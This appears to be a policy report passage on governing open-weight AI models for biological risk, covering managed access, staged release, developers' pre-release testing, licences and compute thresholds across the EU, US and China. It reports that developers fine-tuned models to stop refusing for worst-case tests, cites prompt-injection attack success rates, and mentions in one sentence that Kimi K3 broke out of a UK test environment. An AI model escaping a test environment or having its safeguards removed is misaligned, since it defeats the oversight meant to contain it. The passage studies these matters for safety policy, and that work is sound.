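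Another problem is that a laboratory abroad could publish data that an American one had to protect. Pannu and Bloomfield discussed this in an interview, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. Its published summary stresses American leadership because most high-tier data comes from the United States. If that is right, American rules could address much of the problem at first. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system would eventually need every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules.

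Access rules could also favour rich institutions. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a version of the proposal in the journal *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues ask governments not to exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Including these researchers would take money, because secure systems with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared system, with user fees covering some of the running costs.

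### Managed access to biological tools

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) ask developers of these tools to match their checks on users to the risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic, describes how this works.

There are four risk levels. A tool that predicts whether two proteins interact counts as very low risk, while a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against laboratory measurements counts as high risk. The developer then considers what the user will receive, since downloadable weights call for more caution than an API. Depending on both factors, the developer might check nothing, or might require documents about the project and oversight by the user's institution. An API can also broaden access, since users do not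 need the hardware to run the tool.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, make a related argument for checking users. They say filters on requests and outputs will miss some new threats because nobody can reliably predict from its sequence what a new protein will do. They propose a three-tier system of customer checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. A developer can keep checking its customers only while they depend on its service, which is a reason to keep the weights of the riskiest tools private.

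Managed access would rely heavily on university laboratories, which build many of these models and have little reason to restrict them. The University of Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, says universities took years to start rewarding researchers for publishing software and would probably give no credit for a managed release. A laboratory would also have to pay to run the service for years after its grant ended. Developers interviewed for the NTI paper said they had few established resources to help them assess biological risk or control access.

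Funders could change these incentives by paying for hosting and treating a managed release as a research contribution. Jaime Yassif of NTI says its framework sets out actions for funders and governments as well as developers. But managed access can do little about tools that are already public, including many of the leading ones.

### Tiered release for advanced models

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers for advanced general-purpose models. The developer would have to provide credible evidence that it could control the risks of an open release, which reverses the burden of proof in the usual marginal-risk argument.

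AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and tests with help from specialists in fields such as biology. A developer might present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to evidence. Most models could remain open, and existing ones would not necessarily have to be withdrawn. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let accredited researchers download it, as some medical databases do with their data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, an isolated system that does not give them access to the weights.

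Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without direct access to them. They do not say how much biological ability would make a model too dangerous. They call some tamper-resistant methods promising, though these methods have done poorly in outside tests. If regulators applied the evidence requirement strictly today, a developer would struggle to justify publishing any model that could give serious help with a weapon.

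*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that publishing models above a certain level of biological ability would cause many expected deaths under present defences. Better screening of DNA orders would reduce that number, and much stronger biological defences might eventually remove the risk. The acceptable level of capability would therefore rise only as defences improved, not as developers published more dangerous models.

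### Kim's options for the United States

Özcan and colleagues' plan would work best if developers everywhere followed it. Sophie Kim's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), published in her newsletter The Counterfactual, considers what the United States could do if they did not. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and American officials can't make a Chinese company withhold a model.

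Kim describes four classes of intervention, three of which would apply only if the US government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk, for example after standard tests of their dangerous capabilities. She hopes safeguards will become strong enough to make these three unnecessary. A conditional plan lets officials prepare before they agree on the size of the risk, which is useful when there is so little direct evidence. But they can usually test a Chinese model only after its weights are public, so any measure triggered by the result would come too late to prevent the first copies.

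As evidence that the risk is growing, Kim cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory protocols. She also cites an Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4 raised people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53. She acknowledges that such results have not yet clearly translated into help with making a complete weapon.

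She also discusses a house in Las Vegas where police and the FBI found laboratory equipment and unidentified liquids in January 2026. The house was linked to an illegal laboratory discovered in California three years earlier, and investigators had known of possible Las Vegas connections since then. Nothing in her account suggests that AI was involved. The case is better evidence for stronger controls on laboratories and materials than for limits on models.

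### RAND's layers of defence

RAND's August 2026 report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, combines limits on AI with physical controls. It concentrates on attacks at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. Steph Guerra, its lead author, said in a RAND podcast that AI could make it easier for an attacker to acquire a weapon, help them get around controls on materials, and design agents that do not exist in nature.

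The report recommends nine measures. The last column of the table considers how each group would fare against someone using a downloaded model.

| Purpose | Number of measures | Against a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Mostly useful before publication |
| Screen customers and biological products | 1 | Still works |
| Provide early warning, trace attackers and respond to outbreaks | 3 | Still works |
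| Monitor AI use and share warning signs | 2 | Misses private use of the model |

For example, an attacker might question several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from different sellers. Each company would see only one ambiguous request, but together the requests could reveal a plan, so RAND wants a central system for sharing such information. If the attacker uses only a downloaded model, no AI company sees the questions, and investigators have to rely on the suppliers and sellers. By contrast, Anthropic has reported five cases of people who asked its hosted model, Claude, to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous and concealed which country they were in, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*.

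As monitoring weakens, DNA screening matters more. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter asking the US government to require suppliers to screen DNA and RNA orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, so an attacker refused in one country could try another. It suggests adding screening to the two countries' talks on AI. An agreement would require little of AI developers, since the suppliers would do most of the work, and it would help regardless of which country's open model the attacker had used.

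RAND makes a similar point about the whole strategy, warning that several of the measures lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone and that some will take years to build. This affects the timing of open releases, because a developer that has published a dangerous model cannot take it back while governments build the other defences.

Guerra supports limits on access but opposes blanket bans. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she cites the rules for human genome data, which let researchers use sensitive records without putting them on the open internet.

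### The case against new limits

People who oppose new limits often start by pointing out that biological attacks are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that having the skill to make a weapon doesn't mean wanting to use one. If few people want to carry out such an attack, giving more people the skill may change little.

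The number of people who gain the skill still matters. Suppose 100,000 people could make a weapon and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. There would be one attempt every ten years on average. If a model gave the skill to 5 million people who were equally likely to try, there would be five attempts a year. These figures are invented. Sceptics reply that no model has come close to giving so many people that skill.

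Some disagreements about the size of the risk arise because researchers study different models. Özcan and colleagues compare a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that biological design tools could not independently produce a pandemic pathogen, with an earlier RAND report, which warned that language models were approaching expert performance in biology. Both reports agreed that users still needed considerable expertise. In War on the Rocks, a researcher of AI-assisted bioengineering takes a middle position. The researcher thinks AI already helps moderately skilled people modify existing viruses, but cannot invent new ones from nothing or supply the materials to make them, and considers biologists such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy too dismissive of the risk.

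The evidence from mid-2025 models supports the sceptics, at least for people with no training. A similar trial of trained biologists using a current open-weight model with its refusals removed would be much more informative. If the model helped them little, the case for restricting today's general-purpose models would be weak. A large benefit would be a strong reason for limits even if attacks remained rare, because a single successful attack could kill so many people.

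Researchers also disagree about whether developers can make open models safe enough to publish. In an earlier post, *The Open-Weight Problem*, Kim calls data filtering promising but says researchers have tested it only at fairly small scales. Both advocates of openness and supporters of limits have reason to fund this work. If a skilled team tried hard to restore a model's dangerous biological knowledge and failed, its developer could publish the weights with much less risk. If such attempts kept succeeding, limits on data or weights would be the only options left for the most capable models.

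The strongest argument for openness is that limits on virology tools would take access away from many of the scientists working to prevent the next pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves warn governments to be wary of restricting data, because open access speeds up discovery and makes results easier to reproduce.

Managed access could meet much of this objection, since most defenders in biology work for institutions that can vouch for them. A company defending its network against hackers, by contrast, may have no such institution and may need a capable model within hours. But managed access would serve biologists well only if approvals were quick and fair. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to review a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal.

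## How do open-weight developers respond?

Developers of open-weight models choose their own tests and limits, and most publish little evidence of what a model could do if misused. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that most existing tests suit models that stay on a developer's servers, and it proposes four criteria for testing in proportion to the risks of publishing weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

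RAND's summary of the review does not name the family that met the criteria. It is probably gpt-oss, because Stephen Casper, a co-author of the review, had reported two months earlier that he and his colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had tried to misuse it before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes such testing as uncommon and says it is unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously. A family that fails the criteria may still be harmless, but outsiders have little evidence either way.

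The table compares four releases whose developers have made at least part of their reasoning public.

| Release | Biological threshold | Testing before release | Testing after modification | What the developer held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | High: meaningful help for novices | Company tests, with outside review | Trained to stop refusing and to perform better at biology | The whole release, for extra tests |
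| Thinking Machines, Inkling | No fixed level; compared with existing open models | Company tests and four outside groups | Trained to stop refusing | The smaller model's weights, until testing ended |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Promised at Seoul to set its own | Outside experts and authorities, on hacking | Less restricted version for those testers | The weights, for 23 days |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Red and yellow lines in a framework it co-wrote | Vetted security partners | Recommended in the same framework | The weights, until testing ended |

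### Testing without refusals

Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plan for the worst-case study and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and explained why it declined the others. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent, one of which was to run extra checks on the test of errors in laboratory protocols. That test mattered most in deciding whether the model counted as High, because scores had already passed the baselines on the other three biology tests.

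Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for deciding without external oversight. METR's account shows that outsiders did influence the tests, but OpenAI chose which advice to take and made the final decision itself.

OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned to sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI did not intend these models for chat, but it tested them as chatbots because anyone who downloads an open model can use it that way.

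Thinking Machines, an American start-up led by Mira Murati, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company previewed a smaller version at the same time but waited to publish its weights until it had tested them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested both models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it. The research group FAR.AI, one of four outside organisations with early access, examined the same subjects. Thinking Machines then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking, and their results were comparable to those of existing open models.

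Thinking Machines' test appears to have been less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology. OpenAI specified its attacker's budget, but Thinking Machines doesn't say how much effort its test represents. A group with money and good biological data could probably get more biological capability out of Inkling than the company measured.

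James Zhang's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends that developers state their assumptions about the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test. This would help prevent a result for a lone novice from being taken as reassurance about a trained team. Even a well-specified test has limits. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian MPs that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

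Thinking Machines compared Inkling mainly with open models already available to download. It accepts that finding no new capability is "important but not sufficient", so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, made harmful abilities easier to use.

### Staged release at Mistral and Z.ai

The French company Mistral offered its largest language model, Large 4, through an API on 6 October 2026. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave 27 October as the release date for the weights. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company had promised the weights by the end of the month and published them on 29 October. Neither outlet reports a safety reason for the two-day difference.

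Mistral said that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test a version with fewer restrictions before it released the weights. It also reported that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it had measured among open models. This self-reported figure describes the model before anyone alters it. The two outlets describe only precautions against hacking, which provide no evidence about how Mistral judged biological risk.

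Mistral also limited what the three weeks could achieve by announcing the deadline at launch, because missing it over a bad result would have meant breaking a public promise. Z.ai avoided part of this problem with its staged release of GLM-5.3 by tying publication to the end of its safety evaluations. But Tse and colleagues, who describe the release, don't say what finding would have kept the weights private.

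Z.ai's approach was more cautious than its recent record suggested. GLM-5.2, which it had published about two months earlier, refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, The Next Web reported. Criticism may have influenced the change, although the company cited the risk that people would misuse the model.

Thinking Machines argues that a staged release shouldn't automatically end with published weights. Defenders might first get access through an API, then permission to fine-tune the model on the company's servers, while vetted researchers study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before any open release, and at each stage the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supported. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would be enough to move to the next stage, or what would halt the process. It also has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning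 stage, because it sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service.

Staged release suits cybersecurity better than biology, because 23 days may be enough to repair a software flaw but not to prepare vaccines or laboratory controls. For biology, it is mainly useful because developers can stop before the last stage.

### Meta, Google, Nvidia and the Chinese developers

Meta published no assessment of its most advanced open models of 2025 against its own safety framework. As Tse and colleagues note, Meta acknowledges in that framework that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. Meta has since kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but plans to publish the weights of that model's successor.

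Nearly all published safety frameworks from AI companies include a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Zhang. Whether companies would respect those thresholds under commercial pressure is largely untested.

Google publishes a separate list of prohibited uses for its open Gemma models. Chae and colleagues found that Google's and Meta's model cards used more safety-related terms than most other developers' cards. This reflects more thorough documentation, but a count of terms doesn't measure how well either company tested for biological risk.

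Nvidia has helped the start-up Gray Swan develop 12 safety benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that one of Nvidia's open models, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was the most vulnerable in Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. That test measures how easily AI agents can be manipulated and provides little evidence about biological risks. Gray Swan also found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

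Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. The two companies may have tested privately, but outsiders had to trust their judgement. Moonshot says it aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, but this aim does not cover biology.

The lack of published tests matters more as these models improve. Zhang notes that DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro on many reasoning benchmarks. A developer can no longer assume its open model is too far behind to be dangerous.

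### University teams

Academic developers of biological models rarely face a formal release decision. Few have a safety framework or document any safeguards. Publishing weights makes a team's work easier to reproduce and build on, and it spares the team from paying for servers and vetting users.

Evo 2's developers made their main safety decision before training, when they chose which viruses to exclude from the data. They then published the weights without checking who downloaded them. EvolutionaryScale kept the larger versions of ESM3 on its own servers, which most university laboratories would struggle to afford.

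### Licences, use policies and model cards

Developers who publish weights rely on documents instead of supervision. A model card describes the model, an acceptable use policy lists what people may not do with it, and a licence sets the legal conditions for using, changing and sharing it. Chae and colleagues argue that these documents serve different purposes, and that the present combination is not enough to govern what people do with a model after release.

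About three-quarters of the 500 popular models in a January 2026 sample had model cards with safety fields. Many cards only warned that a model might produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer had tested it or when its safeguards had failed. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the differences in how much the cards covered, so demand from users does not seem to push developers to disclose more.

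Use policies are hard to enforce. A use policy normally binds people only if they agreed to it or had clear notice of it, and an open-source licence grants rights without asking the user to accept anything. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to. Permissive licences can also override a separate list of prohibited uses.

Alibaba's Qwen models, about a fifth of the sample, show how these problems combine. Most carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba publishes its usage policy separately and the model cards don't mention it, so someone could read everything that comes with a model and never learn that the policy exists. DeepSeek included use restrictions in its own licence for its main models, which gives the restrictions a firmer legal basis. It released its distilled models under the permissive MIT licence, alongside the terms of the models they were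 based on.

Chae and colleagues propose putting use restrictions into licences written for open-weight models and standardising the policies. They also propose a safety card stating which earlier models influenced the new one, how the developer trained it to behave safely and what the tests found. Thinking Machines' model Inkling shows why a model's history matters. Axios reports that the company used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory, and almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document on training data.

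Better licences would help most with companies, which have assets and reputations to protect, and might give hosting platforms clearer grounds for removing a model. They would do little to deter someone already prepared to break the law against biological weapons.

Some licence restrictions protect the developer's business and don't reduce the chance of misuse. Mistral released its previous flagship, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, but Large 4 has a modified MIT licence that requires a separate commercial agreement from anyone who wants to offer the model as a service. This protects Mistral from competitors that would resell its model.

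### The November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, offers developers a more complete method. Tse and colleagues ask them to weigh four factors: where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a well-resourced group has modified it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh the fourth. DNA screening counts towards society's defences, so better screening could make it acceptable to publish a more capable model.

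The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even from modified versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, to approved users or through an API while considering publication |
| Red | Model crosses a red line, for example on biological threats | Suspend or postpone release |

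The yellow zone is the main difficulty, because the measures that make a hosted model's risk tolerable mostly don't work on a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues therefore favour restricted or staged access, and say that estimates of the remaining risk should carry wider uncertainty than for hosted models. They do not specify how much evidence a developer would need to move a yellow-zone model to full publication.

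Two parts of the method could also lead to different decisions about the same model. Tse and colleagues set lower danger thresholds for open models because people can modify them, but they also recommend only light evaluation for open models well below the closed frontier. If closed models could already give dangerous help with biology, an open model some way behind them might do the same and still get only light evaluation. A developer would be safer applying the threshold first and using the comparison with closed models only to decide how much further testing to do.

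Society's defences are also hard to judge when a model's weights are public. Tse and colleagues say the same model may be acceptable in a resilient society but not in a less resilient one. Because anyone can download the weights, the developer would have to consider the countries with the weakest screening, where its own government may have little influence.

The framework is voluntary, and a developer with a commercial interest in releasing its models helped write it. Still, outsiders can compare Z.ai's future conduct with it. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, methods, tools or form of release, and to review whether many small increases in risk have added up. They do not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

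### Responsibility for those who run the model

In joint guidance for businesses, Microsoft and Nvidia say that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security. An organisation that runs an open model may therefore have to supply its own filters, access limits and human oversight.

The guidance says a company should first use a cryptographic signature, a kind of digital seal, to check that its copy of the model matches the one the developer published. If there is no signature, the company should record this as an unresolved risk. Testing the model's behaviour can't replace this check, because someone may have altered the model in a way that shows only under particular conditions. The company should then watch for new versions, newly discovered weaknesses and new forms of misuse.

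The guidance's five categories are cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias; none is specific to biology. Some of the advice would still help a university that runs an open model for its scientists. It could log requests, limit access and notice if a staff member repeatedly asked for help with a dangerous biological agent. But the guidance offers no protection against someone who wants a weapon and has a private copy of the model, because they would have to impose those controls on themselves.

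Downstream users also need to repeat the safety tests, since even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken a model's refusals, as Tse and colleagues point out. Repeating them for every published model is currently impractical. Casper and colleagues describe evaluating thousands of published models as an unsolved problem, partly because tests that involve modifying each model take so much computing power.

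### Law, or cost, reputation and competition?

No developer appears to have said that a law made it withhold a model's weights because of biological risk. The EU AI Act is the most plausible legal influence on testing. According to Willison, Inkling uses about 41 billion of its 975 billion weights at a time and trained on 45 trillion fragments of text, images, audio and video. The usual estimate of six operations per active weight per fragment gives about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's figure for chip time implies at most about 1.5 × 10^25. Both models may therefore have needed adversarial testing under the Act.

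The timing is also consistent with the law having influenced both companies. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the duties began to apply in August 2025, and Thinking Machines explained its tests two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. But Thinking Machines does not mention a legal duty in its post, and OpenAI judged gpt-oss against its own Preparedness Framework. The law may have reinforced what both companies already planned to do.

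Mistral's choice of licence for Large 4 suggests that the EU's open-source exemption is a weak incentive. The licence requires a separate agreement for certain commercial uses, which the exemption does not allow, so the model probably does not qualify. Mistral may have lost nothing by this if the model is in the systemic-risk tier, where the exemption does not apply. Large 4 uses about 52 billion weights at a time, so training it on about 32 trillion tokens would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Mistral does not state the model's classification in its documents, according to news.at.

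The clearest effects of law are in China. After the October 2026 export notice, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered their models and still released them openly, so the rule changed their paperwork more than their release decisions. Bloomberg reported in November that Chinese companies were scaling back their models' cyber capabilities while the proposed export ban was pending. This is the strongest sign that a law, or the prospect of one, affects what developers release, but it concerns hacking rather than biology.

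Commercial motives explain more of the remaining choices. Mistral's licence limits rival services, and Alibaba withheld the full weights of its latest flagship after years of building its reputation through open models. Zhang adds that competition and geopolitical rivalry discourage any single developer from holding back. A company that delays a model for biological tests bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while the public gets most of the benefit and a rival may publish a similar model in the meantime.

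Repeating RAND's review would give better evidence of the law's effect, because the first review covered models released up to April 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone. If developers above the EU threshold began to report tests on modified models while comparable developers below it did not, reputation alone would be a hard way to explain the difference.

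## What happens when the same model meets every regime?

Published weights are available in every country at once, so several governments' rules can apply to the same release. The four releases below show how much the results differ. A large Chinese model may need testing for biological risk under EU law, a registration form in China and nothing in California, while a university's DNA model faces no requirements in most places. A limit in one country can delay the spread of a dangerous model but rarely prevents it if developers elsewhere keep publishing. The United States and China began talks on AI in autumn 2026, but their public agenda includes neither open weights nor biological misuse.

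### Four releases and their training compute

Two of the releases are real. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Mistral published Large 4 in October. The other two are hypothetical. One is a language model that an American company with $1 billion in revenue trains with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the other is a university's genomic model, trained on DNA with 10^24 operations. All the compute figures are estimates or assumptions.

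| Release | Training compute | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 (US states, China's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | About 2 × 10^25, estimated | 2 times | One-fifth |
| US company's model | 2 × 10^26, assumed | 20 times | 2 times |
| Mistral Large 4 | Around 10^25, rough estimate | About equal | About one-tenth |
| University genomic model | 10^24, assumed | One-tenth | One-hundredth |

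The K3 figure of 2 × 10^25 operations is Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. ChinaTalk reports it but gives no separate number for K3. The model's design allows a rough check. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion weights active at a time. At six operations per active weight for each word fragment, 2 × 10^25 operations would be enough to train on about 32 trillion fragments. That is plausible, because DeepSeek V3 trained on 14.8 trillion and Inkling on 45 trillion. K3 would fall below the EU threshold only if Moonshot used fewer than 16 trillion fragments, and it would need 160 trillion to reach California's.

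Mistral's figure is less certain. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (2026), a German report on the release, Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. If each chip ran at a third of the H100's full speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 46 days and 10^26 in about 15 months. Large 4 could therefore easily have passed the EU threshold, but probably not the American one. Newer chips would shorten both times. Mistral has promised a detailed technical report, which may settle the question.

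### What each government could require

In the table below, "paperwork" covers documents, registration and notices, and "testing" means the developer must evaluate the model's risks. "Possible prohibition" means officials can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model and penalise a refusal. The Chinese entry for K3 assumes Moonshot released it today under the draft rules.

| Release | EU | California, New York, Illinois | US federal | UK | China |
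|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Testing, possible prohibition | No duty | No duty | No duty | Paperwork |
| US company's model | Testing, possible prohibition | Paperwork | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Mistral Large 4 | Testing and possible prohibition above 10^25, otherwise paperwork | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| University genomic model | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty, unless the university is Chinese |

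K3 crosses the EU's threshold but not California's. It also crosses China's draft threshold because its 2.8 trillion weights exceed the limit of 2 trillion, although its compute is only a fifth of the alternative limit. The timing of the release matters as much as the thresholds. Moonshot published the weights six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers and 11 weeks before China announced its proposal. China's draft exempts weights that are already public, so a licensing requirement could apply only to a successor.

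K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson, but the Institute could not make Moonshot change anything.

The American company's model faces the most rules. The company would have to assess biological risk under the EU Act and describe its assessments under California's law, and it would have similar duties in New York from January 2027. No US federal rule would apply, even if the model were exceptionally good at virology. Chinese export rules don't apply because the technology isn't exported from China.

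Mistral's licence doesn't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, so the company has documentation duties even if Large 4 is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. If the model is above it, the Commission had 23 days between the API launch and the release of the weights to ask Mistral to keep them private, though nothing public suggests that it did.

The genomic model is the most closely connected to biological weapons but triggers the fewest duties. Biden's revoked order would have required a report on it, because its compute is ten times the old biological threshold of 10^23. A Chinese university might need a licence under the draft if it trained the model on unpublished "important data" and offered it as a service. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the draft exempts a model if such data makes up at most 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other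 conditions. For a model trained on 4 trillion DNA letters, that limit would allow 4 billion letters of important data.

### What compute thresholds leave out

Lowering the general threshold would be a poor way to cover the genomic model. A limit of 10^24 would also cover DeepSeek V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24, and many ordinary language models, but would still miss the downloadable version of ESM3. The risk from a biological model depends more on its data than on its training compute, and training on a small, sensitive dataset may need very little compute. A separate biological threshold covers more of these models without affecting chatbots, but it can also miss small ones.

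Distillation creates a similar gap for language models. Suppose the American company uses its large model to write 2 trillion word fragments, then trains a model with 30 billion weights on those and 18 trillion others. The training takes 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If the large model has 500 billion active weights, writing the text takes about 2 × 500 billion × 2 trillion, or 2 × 10^24. The total of 5.6 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold, even though the large model's training used 20 times the threshold. How much biology the small model learned would depend on the text. It would probably know less than the large model, but more people could run it.

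Developers disagree about how common distillation is. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that in September Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, of distilling its models without permission. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

China's draft has two tests that don't depend on compute. The size test would not cover small distilled models. The ranking test could, since ranking in the global top ten for a single specialised ability might be enough. But a dangerous model would not be covered by the ranking test if ten others did better.

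### Limits in one country when others publish

The EU can apply its rules to a foreign developer that supplies the European market, but enforcing them is harder. Moonshot has a reason to cooperate because it sells access to its models and has European customers. A foreign developer with no European customers, staff or assets has much less reason to. The US states have even less influence over K3, because their laws do not cover it.

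A developer can also avoid a rule by withholding its model from one market. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. European businesses would then have reason to avoid the model, but a person who wanted a weapon could still download it from a foreign site. Excluding a country reduces access there if the model is hosted, but if the weights are published it mainly affects people who follow the licence.

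A limit therefore works best when it leads the developer not to publish anywhere. The American company might keep its weights private worldwide to avoid losing European sales. But Özcan and colleagues point out that a model one company considers too dangerous to release "can be freely published by another with minimal evaluation".

Even then, the limit can give people time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. Nobody has shown a similar lag in biology, but if there is one and the American company kept a model private in January 2027, an open model of similar ability might appear in July or August. In that time, DNA suppliers could improve their screening and governments could test the private model to learn what to expect, though the delay would help little unless they did so. Vaccines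 would take much longer.

Restricting computing power may extend the delay. VOA reports that an American rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a source cited by Reuters. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the pressure could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable to such limits.

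Those chip controls would hardly affect the genomic model. Running at a third of full speed, 1,000 H100 chips could train it in about 17 days, and smaller biological models need far less computing power. The controls slow the whole Chinese AI industry, whether its models are dangerous or harmless.

China's own draft could also reduce foreign access to the largest open models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said that new compliance requirements might delay or prevent Chinese companies' work with global cloud providers. Few people can run a model of K3's size on their own machines, so most users would need a cloud provider. Colville also said it was unclear how the promised fast clearance for open-source releases would work. Announcing a limit early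 can also speed up releases because, as ChinaTalk notes, companies have an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the rules become final.

### The US–China talks

An agreement between the two countries that produce most of the leading models would reduce the problem of one publishing what the other withholds. Earlier international meetings did not produce one. Özcan and colleagues report that the declaration from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 had 64 signatories, not including the United States or the UK, and endorsed open-source AI without treating advanced models separately.

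When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

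Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the US-China AI dialogue just over a week before the next summit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected them to discuss keeping people in control of the technology and warning each other about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same agenda. Neither account mentions open weights or biological weapons.

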